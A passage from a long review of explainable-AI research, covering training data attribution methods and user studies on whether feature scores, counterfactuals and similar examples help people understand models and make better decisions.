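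A 30% share therefore doesn't mean that the other 70% were mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, in which removing the most influential sentences outside the target pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The fact results also rest on only 52 facts in the openly licensed texts and 261 in Wikipedia that one model had learned and the other had not. Each model was trained only once, so chance may have decided some of these cases.

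### One fact in fifty documents

Testing with invented facts removes the doubt about where a model learned them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing four-billion-parameter language model on documents about fictitious functions, each of which returned a constant value. In a second task, the documents taught made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. Yu and colleagues varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N.

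On the functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding documents that copied the wording of the test questions but described irrelevant functions cut TRAK's recall to almost zero. No gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 did well on both tasks, helped by the functions' unique names and the rules' distinctive words.

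Part of the decline could be legitimate, since each of fifty documents for one fact has little influence alone, as does each of the 40 similar sales. But the fifty documents should still outrank documents about other functions, and Yu and colleagues found two reasons why they did not.

Scoring a document by the mean of its tokens' scores can rank an irrelevant document above one that states the relevant fact, because only a few tokens state the fact. Suppose three tokens in a 200-token document score 10 and the rest score zero, for a mean of 0.15. An irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.2 then ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document gives the first document a score of 3 and the second 0.2.

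The second reason is the standard loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds −log(p/(1 − p)). If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the standard gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that most helped the model learn the fact can therefore contribute almost nothing to the score. The same factor puts badly fitted examples at the top of influence rankings.

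Yu and colleagues changed both choices. For the dot product of gradients, with fifty documents per fact and the misleading documents included, recall in one model was:

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

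A method with high recall finds the documents that state a fact, but the model may not have needed them. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a test on an existing benchmark of real facts, in which they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the new loss, removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%. With both changes, the drop in accuracy increased from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product.

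Changing the loss therefore helps outside the invented data. Selecting the top tokens made little difference there, raising or lowering the drop by at most six points. It also requires choosing how many tokens to keep, and outside a controlled benchmark there are no known answers to guide that choice. The tests covered only one-token answers, so they don't show how well the changes would work for paragraph-length answers.

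### Whether the methods agree

A user who doubts one list of examples might compare it with a list from another method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

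Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth then ran an easier test of whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only when shared-word methods were paired with embedding methods. These patterns changed little from one model to another.

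The families of methods disagree partly because they measure similarity differently. Shared-word methods often matched documents because they contained the same standard instructions, while gradient and embedding methods grouped documents with similar structure or behaviour. Gradient and embedding methods sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests beside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics were unrelated.

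Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods were right, and agreement within a family is weak evidence that its methods are, since related methods can share an error such as the shrinking gradient. The disagreement between families matters in practice because developers often want to shortlist documents with a fast word search before running a slow gradient method, and the shortlist may leave out documents that the gradient method would have ranked first. Schoenegger and Roth recommend using a faster method from the same family instead.

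## Testing whether people understand the model better

An explanation can be faithful without helping people understand the model. Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do. Simulatability is how accurately people can make these predictions.

Researchers use two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict the output after a change to that case. For example, they might be asked whether the model would still label the Ames house "high" if its living area were 150 square metres instead of 184. An owner planning an alteration would have a similar question.

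### Rules for a fair test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four design rules that no earlier study had used together:

- Test people on different cases from the ones explained. A LIME explanation displays the predicted probability, so anyone who has it can read off the model's answer.
- Compare explained examples with the same examples unexplained, because people learn something about a model just from seeing its outputs.
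- Include equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Otherwise people can score well by guessing the true label, as many may have done in the LEAFAGE study.
- Make people answer every question. If they can skip the hard ones, a method that explains only a narrow range of cases will look better than it is.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations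 and one with them.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. Ten students took a second test with the other dataset and a different kind of explanation. LIME showed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the prediction would almost always stay the same. The decision-boundary method listed a series of edits that eventually changed the prediction to the other label. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set of typical cases, along with the features that made it similar. The composite explanation combined all four.

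The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy rose or fell once they had the explanations. It groups the same answers first by data and then by test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 (significant) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
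| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 (significant) |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The estimates are also imprecise, so LIME's gain on the income data could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points, and some other methods may help by amounts the test was too small to detect. Students always saw the explanations in the second round, so practice could have raised their scores, though the many changes near zero suggest it didn't add much.

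The prototype result also provides little evidence about explaining an existing black box, because the prototype network was built to be explained this way. It makes its predictions by comparing each new case with stored ones.

One film review shows how an explanation can fail a counterfactual test. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. Anchor's rule depended on "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME had given tiny weights to all three replaced words. With explanations, students correctly predicted the new label only 7 times out of 13.

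### LIME and SHAP on house prices

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP on a network that classified Boston housing prices as low, medium or high. The 46 participants worked in machine learning or data science, but most had never used such explanations. In a trial run, people had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the charts, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the five features F1 to F5.

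Participants first answered questions about how the features affected the label "low". The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. SHAP users did worse on a case close to the decision boundary, where disputes are most likely, than on one further away, with average scores of 5.5 and 8.2.

Users next studied three houses with explanations, one from each price class, and then predicted the model's output for two houses it had misclassified. LIME users got 42% of these predictions right and SHAP users 34%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three classes. Many SHAP users gave the house's true class instead of the class the model had predicted.

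Participants then saw explanations of more cases, including misclassified ones and counterfactuals from the other side of the boundary. They answered the same questions about the same two houses again, and the share of correct predictions rose to 65% for LIME and 52% for SHAP. Jalali and colleagues recommend adding such cases to explanations. The increase fits the idea that people need to see where the label changes, but no group repeated the questions without the new cases, so some of the gain may come from answering a second time. No group saw the houses without explanations either, so we can't tell from this study whether LIME or SHAP helped.

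The SHAP charts also changed scale from one house to the next, so a feature with a very small score could still have a long bar. Participants took these bars to mean a large effect. This flaw in the charts would be easy to fix.

### What readers wrongly infer from feature importance

People can also misread a well-drawn chart. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, on explanations of disease-risk predictions. The models, a small decision tree and a logistic regression, were simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding came from how people read the explanations and not from inaccuracies in them.

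Participants saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements as true or false.

| Explanation | What it settles | What it leaves open | Correct on what it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which measurements matter most to the model overall | How a measurement affects a person's result | 68% |
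| Plot of the prediction as two measurements vary | What changing those two would do | How important those two are | 85% |
| Counterfactual | One change that would alter the prediction | How important the changed measurements are | 53% |
| The model itself | How to work out a prediction | The combined effect of several measurements | 50% |

For feature importance, one of the unsettled statements was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction, so participants couldn't infer from them whether the statement was true, although it sounds medically sensible. The study's regression implies that only about 20% of participants recognised this, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. Those who got it wrong were also more confident than those who got it right.

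Counterfactuals were harder to read but led to fewer false conclusions, and 39% of participants recognised what the counterfactuals did not tell them. Easier explanations may therefore need clearer warnings. The bars in this study described the whole model, so the figures may not apply to local scores. But LEAFAGE's bars also do not show the direction of each feature's effect, so an owner could make the same mistake about one house.

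### Counterfactual ranges for house prices

A counterfactual explanation usually gives a single altered case, which shows one point beyond the boundary and not how far the region extends. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether a range works better. They trained a random forest on synthetic data based on the Dutch housing market and recruited 236 people online. Each person saw the model's prices with one of four things:

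- no explanation;
- SHAP feature scores;
- a point counterfactual, which changed the house's features to specific values that would lower the predicted price by 50,000;
- an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each feature instead.

For example, a point counterfactual might give a living area of 120 square metres, and an interval counterfactual 115 to 125.

In the first block of the experiment, participants saw 20 houses with the model's price and any explanation their group received, and estimated each house's true price. The interval group's estimates were significantly closer than those of the group without explanations, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Feature scores and point counterfactuals had no significant effect. However, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that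 ranges are better than points.

The second block was closer to a simulatability test. Participants saw 20 more houses without the model's price and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. No group was significantly better than any other at either task.

Röber and colleagues describe the first result as better understanding of the model, but people who can see the model's price can estimate a house's true price without knowing how the model works. They may just have learned when to adjust the model's price. The second result is more relevant, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that it shows little transfer to predicting what the model would do.

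But the second block was not a very sensitive test. The model's prices tended to follow the true ones, so someone with a good sense of house prices could predict both, which is the problem Hase and Bansal's third rule addresses. Participants also found out the model's price after every house, so the group without explanations had many chances to learn how it priced houses.

### Why preference is weak evidence of understanding

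Asking people which explanation they like takes much less effort than testing their understanding. For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better. The predictions came from neural networks that classified small photographs, the sentiment of tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings. The example-based explanations showed the training cases closest to the input in one of the network's later layers.

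| Data | Most preferred method | How often people chose it when it was an option |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Similar examples | 89.6% |
| Heartbeat recordings | Similar examples | 84.8% |
| Spoken words | Similar examples | 70.9% |
| Tweets | LIME | 70.4% |

For tweets, people chose similar examples only 43.7% of the time. The nearest training tweets often seemed unrelated to the one being explained, while LIME highlighted words whose sentiment was obvious. The study did not include tabular data, such as house records.

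Relying on people's preferences to judge explanations is risky. People gave feature scores low marks partly because some methods highlighted the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane, and they would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. But if the network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, the sky is the most useful thing an explanation could highlight. Similar examples would show other aeroplanes against the sky, which would reassure people without revealing the problem. Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their results show what appeals to people without technical knowledge, not which method is better.

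Studies that measured both how much people liked explanations and how well they understood the model found little connection between the two. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The composite was among the highest rated for both kinds of data but did not reliably improve accuracy. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points, so the ratings may be unrelated to accuracy. In Jalali and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 people who compared the first two test cases found the second one easier, yet none of the 15 answered its questions correctly. LEAFAGE's bars also made people feel they understood the model better, but their predictions got worse.

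Preference still matters for some purposes, since people may ignore an explanation they dislike. It just can't replace a test of what they learned.

### Features that people do not understand

All these displays assume that readers know what the features mean. Most people can picture 184 square metres, but a quality score of 7 means little to an owner who doesn't know who gave it or by what standard. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire for finding features that people don't understand before anyone builds a model. In the study, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol and credit score.

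The final questionnaire has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Some statements cover the feature and its measurement ("I know what this feature measures"), and the others cover its connection with the outcome ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome").

The scale measures what people think they understand, and nobody checked whether they were right. The second group of statements also mixes understanding with approval, because one of them is about whether it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome. Someone who knows exactly what a postcode is but objects to its use in lending would lower its score.

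In the follow-up *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scores to choose a model's features. For each of two datasets, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. To predict who smokes, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and a kidney measurement.

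The two models' accuracy differed by only about 0.1 percentage points on each dataset. However, using only five features may have lowered accuracy. On the smoking data, both models scored about 75%, while models with all 24 features had averaged 83%.

When people compared pairs of written explanations, they said they understood the version with familiar features better in 185 of 300 choices for telecom customers and 200 of 300 for smokers. When other participants rated the explanations separately, the difference was not significant. Like other preference studies, the follow-up did not measure actual comprehension in either test.

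This remedy works only before training. If a finished model uses the liver enzyme, omitting it would make the explanation easier to read but unfaithful, so the developer would have to explain the enzyme instead.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Good user studies are slow and expensive, which helps explain why several of those above were so small. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley proposed replacing participants with language models that can also read images. They adapted five published human studies, told 14 models to act as participants, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

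| What participants did | What the ranking compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their interest in a recommended film | Six kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learned a rule and applied it to new cases | Three conditions | 0.71 |
| Predicted people's income | Three conditions | 0.67 |
| Improved a model by changing its training data | Three conditions | 0.57 |
| Rated plans for getting a loan approved | 200 plans, by how much each would require | 0.51 |

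The correlations look encouraging, but three of the rankings have only three items. Three of the six possible orders of three items give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model ranking at random would reach 0.5 half the time. The fact that almost all the correlations are positive is better evidence than any single correlation, but the 14 models' results are not fully independent, since the models used the same materials and several come from the same developer.

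The human rankings are uncertain too. In the study that taught people a rule, the three groups got 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% of the test questions right. Another group of people might well produce a different order, but Kenny and colleagues treated the published one as fixed. They also tested the models on an invented rule instead of the blood alcohol formula the original participants learned, because the models probably knew that formula already. The loan comparison checked only whether the models, like people, were less willing to carry out plans that required bigger changes. It did not compare the models' ratings with human ratings of the same plans.

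Across 26 pairs of conditions, more of the models standing in for people reproduced the human order when the difference between people's results was larger. On the task of improving a model, where the human differences were small, two of the 14 stand-ins had a correlation of −0.5 with the human results. On a second prediction task, identifying people's professions from short biographies, the stand-ins did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their results.

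These limits matter for simulatability because most effects in human tests have been small. Only the rule-learning study resembles a simulatability test, and its rule was a formula, not a trained black box. None of the five studies checked whether AI models misread explanations the way people do, for instance by taking a long bar to mean that more of a feature raises the risk. If an AI model used in place of human participants never makes this mistake, a misleading chart would score well.

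Kenny and colleagues suggest using the models to narrow down a list of candidate explanations before testing the best ones on people. Based on their evidence, this is more likely to work for choosing between showing similar houses and showing a bar chart than for choosing between two versions of the same bar chart.

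## Testing whether people make better decisions

An analyst who reviews the house model's labels has to decide which ones to accept. The analyst doesn't need to predict the labels, because the screen already shows them. An explanation helps only if it leads to better decisions, whether or not the analyst understands the model better.

### What to compare

A test of whether explanations improve decisions should compare people who see a prediction with an explanation to people who see only the prediction. People who see both often decide better than people who get no help, but the prediction alone might have helped them just as much.

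Researchers also need to score decisions separately for right and wrong predictions. An explanation can simply make people follow the model more often, which helps when the model is right and causes overreliance when it is wrong. An overall acceptance rate, like the one in the LEAFAGE study, doesn't separate these cases.

Suppose analysts who see only the label accept 85% of right labels and reject 50% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 95% of right labels but reject only 30% of wrong ones. Whether the explanation seems to help then depends on how often the model is right:

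| Share of labels that are right | Correct decisions, label only | Correct decisions, label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 82% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 62.5% |

The analysts behave the same way in both rows. The explanation raises their overall accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. Experimenters often include far more errors than the model normally makes, so analysts' overall accuracy in a trial may differ from their accuracy in everyday use.

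### Similar photographs against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested both kinds of explanation against a group that saw only the model's predictions. They recruited 320 people online and showed them photographs, each with an image model's label and its confidence in that label. Participants judged whether the label was right. About half saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the rest saw dogs from 120 breeds.

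One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Another also saw the three most similar training photographs from the class the model predicted. Each of the other groups saw one of three heatmaps. GradCAM computes its heatmap from the model's gradients and activations, while Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best support the label. The third heatmap came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the model.

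| What participants saw besides the label | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and the object-marking heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the object-marking heatmap. On dog breeds, people shown similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score.

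This is probably because examples expose an error only if the viewer can see how they differ from the image being classified. When the model misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But most people can't easily tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter, so photographs of the wrong breed made the wrong label look right. Nearest examples of Kannada digits had similarly misled readers.

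The model was wrong about two-thirds of the images in the test pool, and half of those errors came from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each type occurs in practice. On dog breeds, people shown similar photographs were then right 82.9% of the time, more than any other group and more than the 81.1% from automatically accepting every label above a set confidence level. On the altered dog photographs, however, the confidence score alone worked best, so the examples helped or harmed people depending on which errors they had to catch.

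On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people who saw the confidence score reached 84.8% accuracy, and heatmaps added two to four percentage points. It isn't clear that this gain came from information about the model, since the heatmap that simply marked the object contained none. People who saw that heatmap also rejected more labels than other participants did, which raises accuracy when most labels are wrong.

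Before every question, all participants saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training photographs from it. For the group that also saw similar photographs, the experiment therefore tests only the effect of adding close matches, not the effect of seeing examples for the first time.

Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM explanations averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as in the larger ImageNet result, but the sample is small, and none of the experts worked with the confidence score alone.

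### How examples leave room for a person's own judgement

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud to see why an explanation helped or failed. Half of the participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rest guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction, half with LIME scores and half with the two most similar training cases. Each training case came with its true label and the model's prediction for it.

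The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5%. With examples, participants were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, better than either they or the model did alone. With LIME scores, they were right 60.6% of the time on income and 64.4% on biographies, not significantly better than the 61.1% and 60.0% they scored alone.

The next table combines the two tasks and splits the answers by whether the model was right and whether the participant had been right when working alone.

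| Model's prediction | Participant's answer alone | Correct with LIME scores | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

When the model was wrong, participants shown LIME scores abandoned a correct answer more than half the time. Participants shown examples did better in every row except the last, where they had to give up a wrong answer for the model's right one.

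Chen and colleagues trace the difference to intuition, by which they mean the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision. Participants overrode the model in three situations:

- They already felt sure of a different answer. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the prediction.
- They used their knowledge of the features to find a flaw in the explanation.
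- They saw a sign that the model was unreliable on cases of this kind.

Examples interfered less with participants forming their own opinions, because they could read the case and make up their minds before turning to the examples. In the biographies, LIME's coloured highlights lay over the text, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". The feature-importance bars also required people to judge exact amounts, and some rejected a correct prediction because they thought the model had given a feature slightly too much or too little weight.

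The examples also gave a much clearer sign of unreliability. When the model was wrong about a case, participants gave the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 14 times out of 55 if it had been right about at least one of them. Much of the advantage of examples may therefore have come from showing true labels beside the model's labels. A display of similar houses that omits either label would lose that part of the advantage.

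This may also explain an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did not improve decisions more than feature scores did. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiment showed only examples the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the model's mistakes on similar cases.

These results are exploratory because the study had 26 participants. Most of them had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. They had also judged every case before, which probably strengthened their own opinions. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether LIME scores caused more overreliance than the prediction alone would have. It does show a difference between the two explanations, since both came with a prediction.

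Participants' preferences didn't match their results. Eleven preferred feature scores and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had made better decisions with examples.

### When an explanation makes a wrong score more convincing

An explanation can make people less resistant to an error even when the explanation contains evidence of the error. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

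Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing the positive or negative effect of five features, such as work experience and final grade. The researchers drew these charts themselves instead of computing them from a model. For the low scores, they shifted the bars downwards too, so an above-average grade on the CV could have a strongly negative bar in the chart. They expected such contradictions to reveal the error.

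Participants did notice that something was wrong with the low scores, which they rated as less expected than the accurate ones. Their own ratings differed from the low scores by an average of 27 points, compared with 15 for the accurate scores. The less a participant had expected a low score, the further their rating was from it (correlation 0.67). In a statistical model, violated expectations accounted for about 43% of the extra distance. However, participants reported whether they had expected a score only after giving their own rating, so some may have called it unexpected because they had just disagreed with it.

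Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the low scores than those who did not, and the charts did not make those scores seem more surprising. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. Participants who saw the charts also felt that they understood the algorithm better.

The pull towards low scores was small, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis they ran after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed. The errors were also unusually large and always in the same direction. The finding still matters for an analyst reviewing house values, because a chart that faithfully explains a bad valuation will contain bars that fit it, and the analyst may take that agreement as evidence for the valuation.

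### Wrong reasons for right advice

A flawed explanation can also do harm when the prediction is right, by leading people to reject the prediction or learn the wrong lesson. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group saw only advice from GPT-4o, a language model, which was always correct. Two other groups also saw a short explanation from GPT-4o, which described either the right style or features of another style. A control group had no help. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings alone and described the three styles in their own words.

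| Help during the main task | Correct with this help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the main task, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, but not significantly worse than people given only the advice. They had been able to look up the features of each style, which may have limited the effect of the incorrect explanations.

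The results of Spitzer and colleagues give only weak support for their conclusion that incorrect explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone later. The group with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than any other group in the later test. Its accuracy also fell about as much as the advice-only group's when the help ended, so it is unclear whether the incorrect explanations caused the fall. The written descriptions are better evidence of harm, because the group scored significantly lower on them than the advice-only group.

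"Incorrect" in this study means that a text described the wrong style, not that it was unfaithful to the model. The study also can't measure overreliance, because the advice was always correct and following it was never a mistake.

### Fitting the explanation to the user

Designers can adapt an explanation to a user's expectations by choosing the true reasons that answer the user's question. They can also adapt it to the criteria the user already believes in, but the explanation may then give reasons the model didn't use. For example, an owner who thinks bathrooms determine a house's value might be told that the model relied on bathrooms when it relied on living area.

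*Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested the second approach in an online experiment with 167 people and three decision tasks. The researchers inferred each person's criteria and varied how closely the explanations matched those criteria. Closer matches made people agree with the AI's advice more often in a task with an objective answer and in one that was a matter of taste. In the high-stakes task, closer matches mainly improved how people felt about the explanation and did not improve their decisions.

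Closer matches also made people more alike in how easily the advice swayed them. A group of reviewers might normally catch some errors because its members disagree, and explanations tailored to each member could weaken that protection.

Participants found inaccurate tailored explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the task about taste, and they broadly expected a system to disclose such tailoring. An owner would learn from the disclosure that the explanation had been adapted, but not whether the model had really used bathrooms in its prediction. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend also giving users a way to verify the explanation.

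Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their misleading rules for law students as a group, whereas Yang and colleagues tailored explanations to each person. Meeting users' expectations can increase agreement without improving the decision, so it is not a safe goal on its own.

### The pooled evidence

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured the share of correct decisions in classification tasks. Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations so that trials with different tasks and scales could be compared.

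A prediction with an explanation improved decisions by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (about 4,589 participants). Adding an explanation to the prediction improved them by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If participants' scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points.

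Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. In the comparison with predictions alone, the average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and a non-significant 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference:

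| Explanation added to the prediction | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar or typical examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature importance had a significant effect of its own, but this doesn't mean that it works better than examples, because the interval for examples is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a small harm. The estimate for examples also combines different displays, such as typical cases and nearest neighbours, with or without true labels, and these differences can matter a great deal.

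Haag pooled overall accuracy, so a gain in accuracy when predictions were right could cancel a loss when they were wrong. The meta-analysis also left out experiments in which each person tried several kinds of help, such as Chen and colleagues'. Its average therefore doesn't contradict their result, but it is a reason not to generalise from that result.

### Learning from feedback

Most of these experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust a model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice. Only ten studies had conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

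Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is positive when a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. This is a harder test than Haag's because help can improve a person's decisions and still leave them worse than the AI's.

| Conditions | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

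When people had explanations, feedback was associated with an increase in synergy of about 0.60 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since an analyst who sees the outcome of each case could discover that the model tends to be wrong when it relies heavily on the year of construction, and then treat a high score for that feature as a warning. But no study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions with feedback, and those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

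Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory. An analyst might wait months for a house to sell, and most houses don't sell in a given year. Analysts could practice on past sales with known prices, but an owner, who sees one valuation a year, has almost no opportunity to learn this way.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation can't improve a decision if the person has already used all the relevant information in the case. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses this idea to develop a way to estimate, before running a full trial, how much an explanation could help.

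Guo and colleagues start with an ideal decision-maker who sees a house's whole record and knows exactly how often each kind of record goes with each true value. A program computes the explanation from the record and the prediction, so the explanation contains nothing this person couldn't already work out. They prove that the explanation cannot improve this person's expected result. If the record includes everything the model uses, the prediction can't improve it either.

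Real analysts are not ideal, and explanations can help them in the gap between what the record contains and what they get out of it. Suppose an analyst must decide whether each house is worth more than a certain amount, and half of the houses are:

| What an ideal decision-maker has to go on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the house | 50% |
| The analyst's unaided decision | 80% |
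| The analyst's unaided decision and the explanation | 82% |
| The full record | 90% |

The full record can add 40 percentage points, and the analyst already gains 30 of them, so an explanation can add at most ten more. The content of the explanation provides two of these, and the analyst can gain the other eight only if the explanation prompts them to use the record better. A trial then measures how much of the ten points people gain in practice.

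The proof assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how records relate to prices, so similar training examples seem to have no role, even though past sales come with real prices. An actual analyst does not know this relationship completely. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants learned from the true labels of similar cases, both about the task and about where the model fails.

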